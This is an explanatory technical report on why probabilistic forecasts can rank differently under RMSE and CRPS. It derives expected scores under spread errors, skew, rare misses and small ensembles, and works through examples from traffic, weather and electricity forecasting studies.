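# Why a probabilistic forecast can score well on RMSE and badly on CRPS, and how error growth across lead times is assessed

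## Point forecasts, predictive distributions and the two scores

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the values a future quantity might take, while a point forecast gives a single number. Researchers in weather, traffic and energy forecasting commonly report two scores for probabilistic forecasts, and lower is better on both. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far a single number taken from the forecast, usually its mean, is from the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole distribution is from the outcome.

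RMSE and CRPS can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, ran thirteen models on a day of hourly road-occupancy readings from 963 highway sensors around San Francisco. MVEN, a neural network that turns injected random noise into sample forecasts, had the lowest RMSE after rescaling, 0.951 against 1.019 for LSTM-QR, a recurrent network that predicts quantiles. But LSTM-QR had the best CRPS of the thirteen, 0.0077 against 0.0082 for MVEN. The reversal was far larger on a monthly series of airline passengers, where a generative model called K2VAE had a lower rescaled RMSE than TimesFM-2.5, a general model pretrained on many time series (0.78 against 0.91), but a CRPS three times as high (46.2 against 15.5). Each comparison rests on one forecast start and one training run, so neither is enough to establish which model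 is better in general.

### What the forecaster issues

Traffic speed is a convenient running example. METR-LA, a public dataset used in *Persistent Homology-induced Graph Ensembles for Time Series Regressions* (2025), holds four months of speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles, recorded every five minutes. A typical task with data of this kind, and the one in *CoReFlow* (2026), is to forecast the next hour at every sensor from the past hour of readings, which means twelve future values per sensor. A forecast's lead time is the time between issuing it and the moment it refers to, and the forecast horizon is the longest lead time issued. Not every paper keeps this distinction; *Teger* (2026) forecasts traffic 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead and calls all three lead times horizons.

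For one sensor at one lead time, the forecaster issues a predictive distribution. This can be a formula, such as a normal distribution with a stated mean and standard deviation, or a list of quantiles, the values that the speed should stay below with probability 10%, 20% and so on. Many recent models instead issue an ensemble, a set of sampled futures called members. *Double-Diffusion* (2025), a model for urban sensor networks, draws 32 members, and Besher and colleagues drew 100 from each of their models.

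A model can forecast 60 minutes ahead either recursively or directly. A recursive model predicts the speed five minutes ahead, treats that prediction as a reading, and uses it to predict the next five minutes, for twelve steps in total. In an ensemble, each member goes through these steps separately. *Collaborative Deterministic-Probabilistic Forecasting for Diverse Spatiotemporal Systems* (2025) includes a recursive model, TimeGrad, among its comparison models. A direct forecast takes one step, using a model trained for that lead time. In practice, one network often predicts all the lead times in a single pass, as in *CoReFlow*, whose last layer outputs an array of sensors by twelve time steps.

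The recursive model carries its earlier errors into later predictions. The direct model avoids this, but nothing in it ties one lead time to the next. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a 2025 memorandum from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that a river model that does not build on its previous predictions may break the water balance between one time step and the next.

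### RMSE, MAE and the number they score

Suppose there are $n$ forecast cases, with point forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$. RMSE and its close relative, the mean absolute error (MAE), are

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-y_i)^2},\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i-y_i|.$$

Both need a single number $x_i$, which can be the predictive distribution's mean, its median, or one member picked at random. *CoReFlow* and *Double-Diffusion* both use the ensemble mean. The squared error of the members, averaged over the ensemble, equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the variance of the ensemble. Scoring one random member instead of the mean therefore adds that variance to the squared error, on average. Where the spread matches the typical error of the mean, as it should in a good large ensemble, this raises RMSE by about 41%, a factor of $\sqrt2$,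 with no change in the model. From here on, RMSE means the RMSE of the ensemble mean unless stated otherwise.

Mean and median also suit different scores. Let $Y$ be the uncertain outcome and $x$ the point forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts,

$$E(Y-x)^2=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(E\,Y-x)^2,$$

and the forecaster controls only the last one, which vanishes when $x$ is the mean. Expected absolute error behaves differently. Nudging $x$ upward adds to the error whenever $Y$ lies below and takes away from it whenever $Y$ lies above, so the error stops falling at the point with equal probability on either side, which is the median.

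Suppose a sensor is near a junction that jams on some afternoons, and the speed there in an hour will be 60 mph with probability 0.7 or 20 mph with probability 0.3. The mean is 48 mph, a speed that will not occur, and the median is 60 mph. Forecasting 48 mph gives an expected RMSE (the root of the expected squared error) of 18.3 mph and an expected MAE of 16.8 mph. Forecasting 60 mph gives 21.9 mph and 12.0 mph. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities can't minimize both errors with a single point forecast.

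Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives an extreme example of this using simulated daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the true mean for each day and reported it. Another, the "pessimist", reported 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had a much lower mean squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher mean absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. When an equally informed forecaster reported the median instead, the mean absolute error fell to 0.86.

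Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which score will be used or which feature of the distribution to report. Murphy and Daan had also asked in 1985 that the score match the directive, so that squared error is a fitting measure if forecasters are told to forecast the mean. Traffic papers do not always follow this advice. *CoReFlow* and *Double-Diffusion* compute MAE from the ensemble mean, which may make an ensemble look worse than its median would where speeds are skewed.

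### CRPS in three forms

CRPS needs no such choice, because it takes in the whole distribution. Write $F(z)$ for the forecast probability that the outcome will be $z$ or less. Once the outcome $y$ is known, the matching curve is a single step, $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$, which is 0 below $y$ and 1 from $y$ upward. CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two curves:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz .$$

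At any one threshold, the forecast gives a probability for an event such as "the speed will be at most 50 mph". The squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) is the Brier score, the standard penalty for yes/no forecasts. CRPS is the Brier score summed over every possible threshold, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

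An equal expression uses distances between samples. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,E|X-X'| .$$

The CRPS is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of draws. This form is convenient for ensembles.

There is also a version in terms of quantiles. Let $q_\tau$ be the forecast quantile at level $\tau$. The pinball loss $\rho_\tau$ charges $\tau(y-q_\tau)$ when the outcome lands above the quantile and $(1-\tau)(q_\tau-y)$ when it lands below. At the 90% level, then, a quantile that turns out too low costs nine times as much per mph as one that turns out too high. Averaging over all levels and doubling gives CRPS again:

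$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y,q_\tau)\,d\tau .$$

*Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) sets out all three expressions together. Papers differ in how they handle the factor 2. *Tyan-WP* (2026), on wind power, reports CRPS next to the average pinball loss without the 2, so its pinball values would be about half its CRPS values even for a perfect set of closely and evenly spaced quantiles. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) leaves the 2 out of the identity itself, although the loss it defines is the ordinary pinball loss. Anyone comparing numbers across papers should check which convention each one follows.

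### A three-member ensemble by hand

Suppose the three members for one sensor are 48, 54 and 63 mph, and the speed turns out to be 57. For $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the formula in the ECMWF memorandum is

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M|x_j-y|-\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{j=1}^M\sum_{k=1}^M|x_j-x_k| .$$

The members' absolute errors are 9, 3 and 6 mph, which average 6 mph. The distances between the members are 6, 9 and 15 mph, which sum to 30. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 60, and dividing by $2\times3^2=18$ gives 3.33. The CRPS is $6-3.33=2.67$ mph.

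The threshold integral gives the same answer. The forecast curve $F$ climbs by a third at each member:

| Speed range (mph) | $F(z)$ | Outcome step | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 to 54 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 54 to 57 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 57 to 63 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 6 | 0.67 |

The pinball calculation gives the same result. The members are treated as quantiles at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, the midpoints of three equal slices of probability. Their losses are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1.33, and doubling that gives 2.67.

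CRPS uses the squared difference between the two curves, although it is often described, including in the ECMWF memorandum, as the area between them. For the forecast in the table, the area without squaring would be $2+2+2=6$, which is the average miss of the members. A forecaster judged on that area would do best to state the median as a certainty even when uncertain, an incentive that squaring removes.

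A single-value forecast is an ensemble of one member, so the distance between members is zero and CRPS reduces to the absolute error, $|x-y|$. Its average over many cases is the MAE. CRPS and MAE are both in the units of the forecast quantity, here mph, so a single-value forecast can be compared directly with a distribution. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) relies on this when it divides its probabilistic score by the MAE of a mean forecast. *Double-Diffusion*, by contrast, gives no CRPS for models that issue only one number.

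In the worked example, the single value 55 mph, the mean of the three members, would have scored 2, better than the ensemble's 2.67. One case is weak evidence, since a confident guess will sometimes be close. The same comparison over a whole test is more informative. On the airline series, K2VAE's MAE was 18.0 thousand passengers and its CRPS was 46.2, so it would have scored far better by issuing only its point forecast. The distribution helped TimesFM-2.5, which had an MAE of 24.2 and a CRPS of 15.5. Besher and colleagues attributed K2VAE's poor CRPS to intervals that were much too wide.

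### Where CRPS came from

CRPS grew out of work on how to question experts. In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1973) wanted a payment rule that would encourage people to state honest probabilities for a continuous quantity. Existing rules used the probability density at the exact outcome and gave no credit for probability placed nearby. Matheson and Winkler instead scored the stated probability of falling below a threshold with a quadratic yes/no rule, then integrated that score over all thresholds. They note in a footnote that a colleague named Brown had derived an apparently equivalent rule in a different way.

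The same report builds another family of rules from the "newsboy problem", in which a seller must decide how many papers to order and loses different amounts on unsold copies and missed sales. These rules integrate the pinball loss over quantile levels. The simplest members of the two families are the same score up to a constant factor and a term that the forecaster cannot influence, although Matheson and Winkler called the families completely different. Arnold and colleagues credit the quantile form of CRPS to Laio and Tamea in 2007. The usual citation for CRPS is Matheson and Winkler's 1976 journal article, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*.

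### Proper scores

The property that Matheson and Winkler were after now goes by the name of propriety. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows the distribution $Q$ but is free to report any distribution $P$. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the penalty the forecaster then expects. The score is proper if

$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

so that no false report can beat the honest one on average. It is strictly proper if the honest report is the only one that does this well. (Some authors flip the sign and treat higher scores as better.) CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The squared error of the mean is proper but not strictly so, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same expected score, whatever its width or shape.

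The jam-prone sensor shows the difference. Its true chances are 70% for 60 mph and 30% for 20 mph, and four forecasters report as follows:

| Report | Expected RMSE of the mean | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 48 mph for certain | 18.3 | 16.8 |
| 60 mph for certain | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| 60 mph at 80%, 20 mph at 20% | 18.8 | 8.8 |
| 60 mph at 70%, 20 mph at 30% | 18.3 | 8.4 |

The forecast in the last row, which gives the true odds, has the lowest CRPS but only ties with the single-value forecast of 48 mph on RMSE. The 80/20 forecast gets the odds slightly wrong, so its RMSE is higher than that of the single-value forecast, but its CRPS is roughly half as large. This is the reversal from the start of the section, and here it is not due to chance.

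Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. More testing will therefore not necessarily make the RMSE and CRPS rankings agree.

This report uses calibration and sharpness in the sense of Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens, so that speeds given a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time. Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distributions. It depends only on the forecasts and is desirable only when they are also calibrated.

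## How a wrong spread raises CRPS and leaves RMSE unchanged

RMSE depends only on the centre of a forecast, so stating far too much or too little uncertainty doesn't change it. Either error makes CRPS worse, and for normal distributions a short formula gives exactly how much worse.

Suppose a model repeatedly forecasts the speed at one traffic sensor, and the outcomes differ from its mean forecast by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The model issues a normal distribution around its mean forecast, with spread $\sigma$. RMSE is then $s$ for any $\sigma$. If the mean is instead estimated from $M$ random ensemble members, sampling noise adds $\sigma^2/M$ to the expected squared error. The ratio $\sigma/s$ is called the spread-error ratio. The forecast is too narrow, or overconfident, when the ratio is below 1, and too wide when it is above 1.

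### Deriving the expected CRPS

CRPS can be written in terms of distances between draws as $E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$. Each expectation is the mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero, which is $v\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8v$, for a standard deviation $v$.

The gap between a draw $X$ and the outcome $Y$ has two independent sources, the error of the mean and the scatter of the draw. Their variances add, so the gap has variance $s^2+\sigma^2$ and an average size of $\sqrt{2(s^2+\sigma^2)/\pi}$. Two independent draws differ with variance $2\sigma^2$, which makes their average distance $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, the value that *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) also gives. Subtracting half of the second average from the first leaves

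$$E\,\text{CRPS}=\frac{\sqrt{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}-\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

The subtracted $\sigma$ lowers the expected CRPS as the forecast widens, while the square root raises it. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, widening the forecast barely changes the square root, so a little spread is better than none. When $\sigma$ is far above $s$, the square root grows about 1.4 times as fast as $\sigma$, so further widening raises the expected CRPS. The two rates are equal where $2\sigma^2=s^2+\sigma^2$, which means $\sigma=s$. The expected CRPS is therefore lowest when the forecast spread matches the true size of the errors, where it equals $s/\sqrt\pi$, or about $0.564s$.

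The result agrees with the published formula for a single normal forecast. With $z=(y-m)/\sigma$, where $m$ is the forecast mean, *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025) gives

$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\Big(z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac1{\sqrt\pi}\Big),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Over many cases $z$ is normal with standard deviation $k=s/\sigma$. The average of $2\varphi(z)$ is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, and the average of $z(2\Phi(z)-1)$ is $k^2$ times as large. Together they make $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{1+k^2}$, and multiplying by $\sigma$ gives back $\sqrt{2(s^2+\sigma^2)/\pi}$. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, published a more general expression that allows for bias, and with the bias set to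 zero it is the same formula.

### What each spread costs

The table uses $s=1$. For a sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 mph, every entry except the percentages would be five times as large.

| Stated spread $\sigma$ | RMSE | Expected CRPS | Excess over the right spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.798 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.681 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.610 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.564 | none |
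| 2 | 1 | 0.656 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.831 | 47% |

The first row is a forecast with no stated uncertainty, so its CRPS is the mean absolute error. Overconfidence can raise CRPS by at most this 41%, but excess width can raise it without limit. Once $\sigma$ passes $2\sqrt2\,s$, about 2.8 times the true error, the forecast scores worse than its mean would alone.

Doubling the spread raises CRPS by 16.2%, exactly twice the 8.1% increase from halving it, and this ratio is not specific to normal distributions. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) proved that CRPS is always lower for a forecast too narrow by some factor than for one too wide by the same factor, provided that the forecast and the truth differ only in scale. The excess CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true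 one, added up along the axis. If a forecast is half as wide as the truth, stretching the axis by a factor of two makes the two curves match those of the truth and a forecast twice as wide. The gaps keep the same heights but extend over twice the distance, so the total doubles.

If CRPS is the only score, a forecaster unsure of the right spread therefore has a mild reason to err on the narrow side. This is consistent with CRPS being a proper score, since both of the forecasts being compared are wrong.

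### A forecaster that wins on RMSE and loses on CRPS

Two forecasters predict the same quantity. Forecaster A's mean is more accurate than forecaster B's, but A's spread is far too narrow for its errors, while B's spread matches its larger errors.

| | Error of the mean, $s$ (RMSE) | Stated spread $\sigma$ | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.681 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.621 |

A's RMSE is 9% lower than B's, but its CRPS is about 10% higher. Widening A's spread to 1.0 would cut its CRPS to 0.564 and give A the better score on both measures.

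The percentages in the earlier table also show how large an advantage in RMSE a wrong spread can cancel. When the spread is right, CRPS is proportional to RMSE, so B could have an RMSE up to 21% higher than A's and still have the lower CRPS. Against a forecaster that stated no uncertainty, the margin would be 41%.

Real systems can have spread errors in the same direction as A's. *STIPP* (2026), which corrects weather forecasts over the French Alps, reports too little spread for temperature, humidity and wind in every version of its model.

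### How large a spread error has to be

A's spread is only a quarter of what it should be, and the reversal depends on an error of about that size. The CRPS curve is almost flat near the correct spread, so a spread 25% too narrow raises the expected CRPS by less than 2%, which would be hard to tell from chance in many tests. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024) reported a related result in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*. They showed that for normal distributions the Cramér distance, which equals the excess expected CRPS, gives differences in width less weight than the plain area between the two cumulative distribution curves does.

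By Leutbecher and Haiden's general expression, a constant bias of $0.57s$ in the forecast mean would raise CRPS as much as doubling the spread. The bias would also raise RMSE by 15%, whereas doubling the spread would not change it.

The formula can also be run backwards, to ask what spread error would explain an observed score. If a forecaster's CRPS is $c$ times the value that the right spread would give, then

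$$\frac{\sigma}{s}=c\pm\sqrt{2(c^2-1)} .$$

For example, CRPS is 10% too high when the spread is either 0.45 or 1.75 times the true error. Above $c=\sqrt2$, only the plus sign gives a positive spread, so the forecast must be too wide.

K2VAE's scores on the airline series (MAE 18.0, CRPS 46.2) allow a rough test of whether its intervals were too wide. If the errors were normal, an MAE of 18.0 would correspond to $s\approx22.6$, and the right spread would have given a CRPS of about 12.7. The actual CRPS was 3.6 times that, which implies a spread between eight and nine times the true error. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, but it is consistent with overly wide intervals, and overconfidence could not have produced a CRPS this high.

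Real errors are not exactly normal, and both $s$ and $\sigma$ vary from day to day, but the formula still seems to work fairly well in weather forecasting. Leutbecher and Haiden compared it with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble and found it a good approximation for upper-air variables several days ahead. They also found that CRPS responds rather weakly to day-to-day variation in the spread. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, proved a more general version in which the spread may vary. If the distributions are normal and the miscalibration does not depend on the forecast, CRPS is a fraction of RMSE that depends only on the calibration and on how much the spread varies. They tested the relationship for perfectly calibrated ensembles in simulated two-dimensional turbulence, where it held approximately even though the distributions were not normal.

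When a forecast is biased, meaning its mean is consistently too high or too low, extra spread partly compensates for the error, so the CRPS-minimising $\sigma$ is larger than the standard deviation of the errors. If the bias equals that standard deviation, the best $\sigma$ is about one and a half times as large as either. Leutbecher and Haiden warn that tuning a biased ensemble on the CRPS of its raw output will therefore make it too wide, and the extra spread will remain if the bias is later removed.

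The ECMWF memorandum lists too much spread, too little spread, bias, lack of skill and an occasional wildly wrong member among the possible causes of a high CRPS, and the score alone doesn't show which is present. In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden examine a new version of ECMWF's model that raised the CRPS of tropical temperature forecasts by several percent at the 250 hPa pressure level, roughly 10 km up. Using the normal formula, they attributed 86% of the change to bias, 14% to larger random errors in the ensemble mean, and less than 0.1% to changes in spread. The bias had shifted by less than 0.1 K, but it was already about as large as the random error, so even a small shift raised the CRPS noticeably.

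### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to CRPS is the logarithmic score, $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast's probability density and $y$ is the outcome. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) defines it so that lower is better. Like CRPS, it is strictly proper. It uses only the density at the outcome, and Matheson and Winkler offered an alternative to rules of this kind.

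In the normal setting, stating $\sigma$ instead of $s$ raises the expected logarithmic score by

$$\log\frac{\sigma}{s}+\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12 .$$

This is half the excess that Buchweitz and colleagues give for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is related to the logarithmic score and uses only the forecast's mean and variance. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the middle term grows without limit.

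The two scores have different units, so their raw penalties are not comparable. One common measure is the RMSE at which a rival with the right spread would only tie with a forecaster whose own RMSE is 1:

| Stated spread $\sigma$ | Rival's RMSE for a tie on CRPS | Rival's RMSE for a tie on the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 452 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
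| 2 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 1.92 |

The logarithmic score penalises spreads that are too narrow or too wide more heavily than CRPS does, and the difference is much larger for severe overconfidence. Forecaster A, with its spread of 0.25, would have a worse logarithmic score than a rival whose errors were 400 times as large, provided that the rival's spread matched its errors. Halving the spread also gives a better CRPS than doubling it, but a worse logarithmic score.

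The difference comes from outcomes far out in the tails, where the logarithmic penalty rises much faster than CRPS. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) illustrate this for a normal forecast in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*. If A's mean is off by 1, which is four of its stated standard deviations, its CRPS is 0.86 and its logarithmic score is 7.5. If the mean is off by 2, the CRPS is 1.86 and the logarithmic score is 31.5. CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error, and the logarithmic score roughly in proportion to its square.

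*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes CRPS as penalising over- and underconfidence similarly, and the logarithmic score as penalising overconfidence severely. "Similarly" is fair when comparing the two scores, although doubling the spread still raises CRPS about twice as much as halving it.

Buchweitz and colleagues found the same tendencies in real rankings from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research groups, and from the M5 competition on retail sales. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the logarithmic score as on CRPS, while those with narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high on CRPS as on the logarithmic score. The two rankings could differ a good deal. Among the ten leading Covid-19 forecasters, SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete was sixth on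 the logarithmic score and second on CRPS.

Some argue that an unlimited penalty is desirable because it makes forecasters think carefully about every possible outcome, however unlikely. Critics reply that very small probabilities are hard to assess, and that forecasters may invent them just to avoid an infinite score. The organisers of FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest, avoided infinite scores by cutting the score off at −10, on a scale where higher was better. As *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out, the truncated score is no longer proper, whereas CRPS stays finite without truncation.

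An ensemble has no density, so anyone using the logarithmic score must first fit a smooth curve to the members. Jordan and colleagues warn that when the outcome falls in the tails, the result can depend heavily on how much smoothing that curve applies. The logarithmic score and CRPS also differ most in those cases. CRPS needs only the members, but a forecaster who must avoid rare, confident mistakes may still want to use the logarithmic score as well, because a spread one quarter of the true uncertainty would raise even A's CRPS by only 21%.

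## Other reasons the two scores rank forecasters differently

A spread that is too wide or too narrow overall is only one reason RMSE and CRPS can disagree. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve models on ten continuously updated data streams, including river flow, air quality and bitcoin prices. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank on RMSE (3.30) but only the ninth best on CRPS (9.20). Toto-1.0, another pretrained model, had the worst average rank on RMSE (10.70) but the second best on CRPS (2.95). Such reversals can come from the outcomes, the forecasts, or the way a paper calculates and averages its scores.

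### Skewed outcomes

Household electricity use is skewed, with many moderate days and a few very high ones. The exponential distribution is a simple stand-in for such a quantity. With a mean of 1, it has a standard deviation of 1 and a median of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The table gives expected scores for several forecasts of an exponentially distributed outcome.

| Forecast | Number used for RMSE and MAE | RMSE | MAE | CRPS |
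|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean, for certain | 1 | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| The median, for certain | 0.693 | 1.046 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| The exact distribution | its mean | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.500 |
| The exact distribution | its median | 1.046 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| A normal distribution with mean 1 and spread 1 | its mean | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.526 |

Forecasting the mean gives an RMSE equal to the standard deviation. Forecasting the median instead adds the squared gap between the mean and the median, $0.307^2=0.094$, to the mean squared error. If the forecast is the exact distribution, a forecast draw and the outcome differ by 1 on average, as do two forecast draws, so the CRPS is $1-\tfrac12=0.5$.

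If a paper takes the median as the point forecast, a forecaster who gives the exact distribution has a 4.6% higher RMSE than one who forecasts the mean with certainty, but a 32% lower CRPS. The shape of the distribution also affects CRPS. The normal forecast has the right mean and spread, but its CRPS is 5% higher than that of the exact distribution, partly because it gives a 16% probability to negative values, which are impossible.

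*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026), which used data from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, treated mean forecasts as medians in an early run. Two tree-based models minimised squared error, so they estimated the mean, and about 57% of outcomes fell below their forecasts. After a switch to absolute error, which targets the median, the share was 51%. *LiveHouse-TS* avoids this mismatch by using each model's mean for RMSE and its median for the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

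### Rare large misses

RMSE squares errors, so a large error has much more weight in it than in CRPS. Suppose an erratic forecaster misses by 1 in 99 cases and by 10 in one case, while a steady forecaster misses by 1.3 every time. Both issue single values, so CRPS equals MAE. The erratic forecaster has the higher RMSE (1.41 against 1.3) but the lower CRPS (1.09 against 1.3). The one miss of 10 makes up half of the erratic forecaster's total squared error but only 9% of the total absolute error.

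The two scores still rank the forecasters differently when both issue distributions. If they state normal distributions with spreads of 1 and 1.3, their CRPS values are 0.69 and 0.78, so the erratic forecaster scores better. Even when the outcome is far outside a normal forecast, CRPS is only about the distance from the mean minus 0.56 times the spread.

Toto-1.0's results fit this pattern. Its average rank on MAPE was 5.05, far better than its rank on RMSE, and Wen, Zhou and colleagues found that its performance fluctuated greatly over time. A few extreme samples can pull a forecast's mean far from its median, which would worsen RMSE most. This evidence is only suggestive, because MAPE also gives more weight to errors on small outcomes. TimesFM-2.5 ranked well on both RMSE and MAPE, so its poor CRPS more likely comes from the distribution around its central forecast.

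When errors are normally distributed, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE, and a much higher ratio is a sign of large misses. In *DiffSTG*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested several models on fine-particle pollution in Beijing. MC Dropout, which makes an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a network, had almost the same MAE as Latent ODE, another neural model (20.80 against 20.61). Its RMSE was 26% higher (40.54 against 32.27), but its CRPS was slightly lower (0.45 against 0.47).

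### Spread that is right only on average

Suppose half of all days are calm, with forecast errors of standard deviation 0.5, and half are unsettled, with errors of standard deviation 1.5. Three forecasters issue the same correct mean each day, so they all have an RMSE of $\sqrt{(0.5^2+1.5^2)/2}=1.118$. They differ only in the spread they state. The CRPS values below come from applying the CRPS formula for a normal distribution to each kind of day and averaging the results.

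| Spread on calm days | Spread on unsettled days | RMSE | Spread-error ratio | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.118 | 1 | 0.564 |
| 1.118 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 1 | 0.697 |

Stating a constant spread raises CRPS by 7%, and swapping the spreads for the two kinds of day raises it by 24%. Even the 7% increase can reverse a ranking. If the constant-spread forecaster's errors and spread were 5% smaller every day, it would have a lower RMSE than the forecaster in the top row (1.06 against 1.12) but still a higher CRPS (0.574 against 0.564). Still, 7% is a small increase for ignoring a threefold difference in uncertainty, in line with what Leutbecher and Haiden found for real weather forecasts.

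The spread-error ratio is 1 in every row because the calculation averages the variances and then takes the square root. Averaging the standard deviations instead would give the perfect forecaster in the top row a ratio of 0.89, making it look overconfident. According to Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for reliability even when calculated correctly, because errors in different regimes can offset each other.

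A forecast's spread can also be wrong at particular lead times. Neupane compared a rule that repeats the last day's electricity use with one that repeats the use on the same weekday of the most recent week. Over the first seven days, their MAEs were almost identical (7.04 and 7.05 kWh), but the last-day rule's spread grew with the square root of the lead time, far faster than its errors. The two rules had matching CRPS one day ahead, but the last-day rule's CRPS was 17% higher over the first week and 42% higher over 30 days. Its 80% intervals covered 96% of outcomes in the first week, so its spread was also too wide on average.

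### Too few ensemble members

A small ensemble scores worse than the distribution it comes from, and the effect is about twice as large on CRPS as on RMSE. To see why, suppose the forecast is perfectly calibrated, so the $M$ members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution. Let $g$ be the average distance between two such draws.

The average distance from a member to the outcome is then $g$. The usual CRPS formula also averages the distances over all $M^2$ pairs of members, but $M$ of these pairs match a member with itself and contribute zero. Their average is therefore only $(1-1/M)g$, and

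$$E\,\text{CRPS}_M=g-\frac12\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)g=\frac g2\Big(1+\frac1M\Big).$$

With unlimited members the CRPS would be $g/2$, so using only $M$ members inflates it by a fraction $1/M$. The squared error grows by the same fraction. If the distribution has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome contributes $\sigma^2$ and the sampling noise in the ensemble mean adds $\sigma^2/M$, which gives $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$. RMSE therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+1/M}$. Neither result requires a normal distribution.

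| Members | Rise in CRPS | Rise in RMSE | Spread with the lowest CRPS, relative to the right spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 25% | 12% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 6% | 0.79 |
| 50 | 2% | 1% | 0.96 |

Suppose we compare an eight-member ensemble with a forecast issued as a formula for the probability distribution. If the ensemble's underlying errors and spread are both 8% smaller, its RMSE will be 2% lower but its CRPS will be 3.5% higher.

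The last column of the table is for normal forecasts. When a forecast is not calibrated, the CRPS inflation is the average distance between two members divided by $2M$. *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information* (Zamo and Naveau, 2017) traces this expression to earlier work. A narrower ensemble therefore has less inflation, and *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) warns that the usual formula favours models with lower spread for this reason. With eight members, the expected score under this formula is best when the spread is 21% too small.

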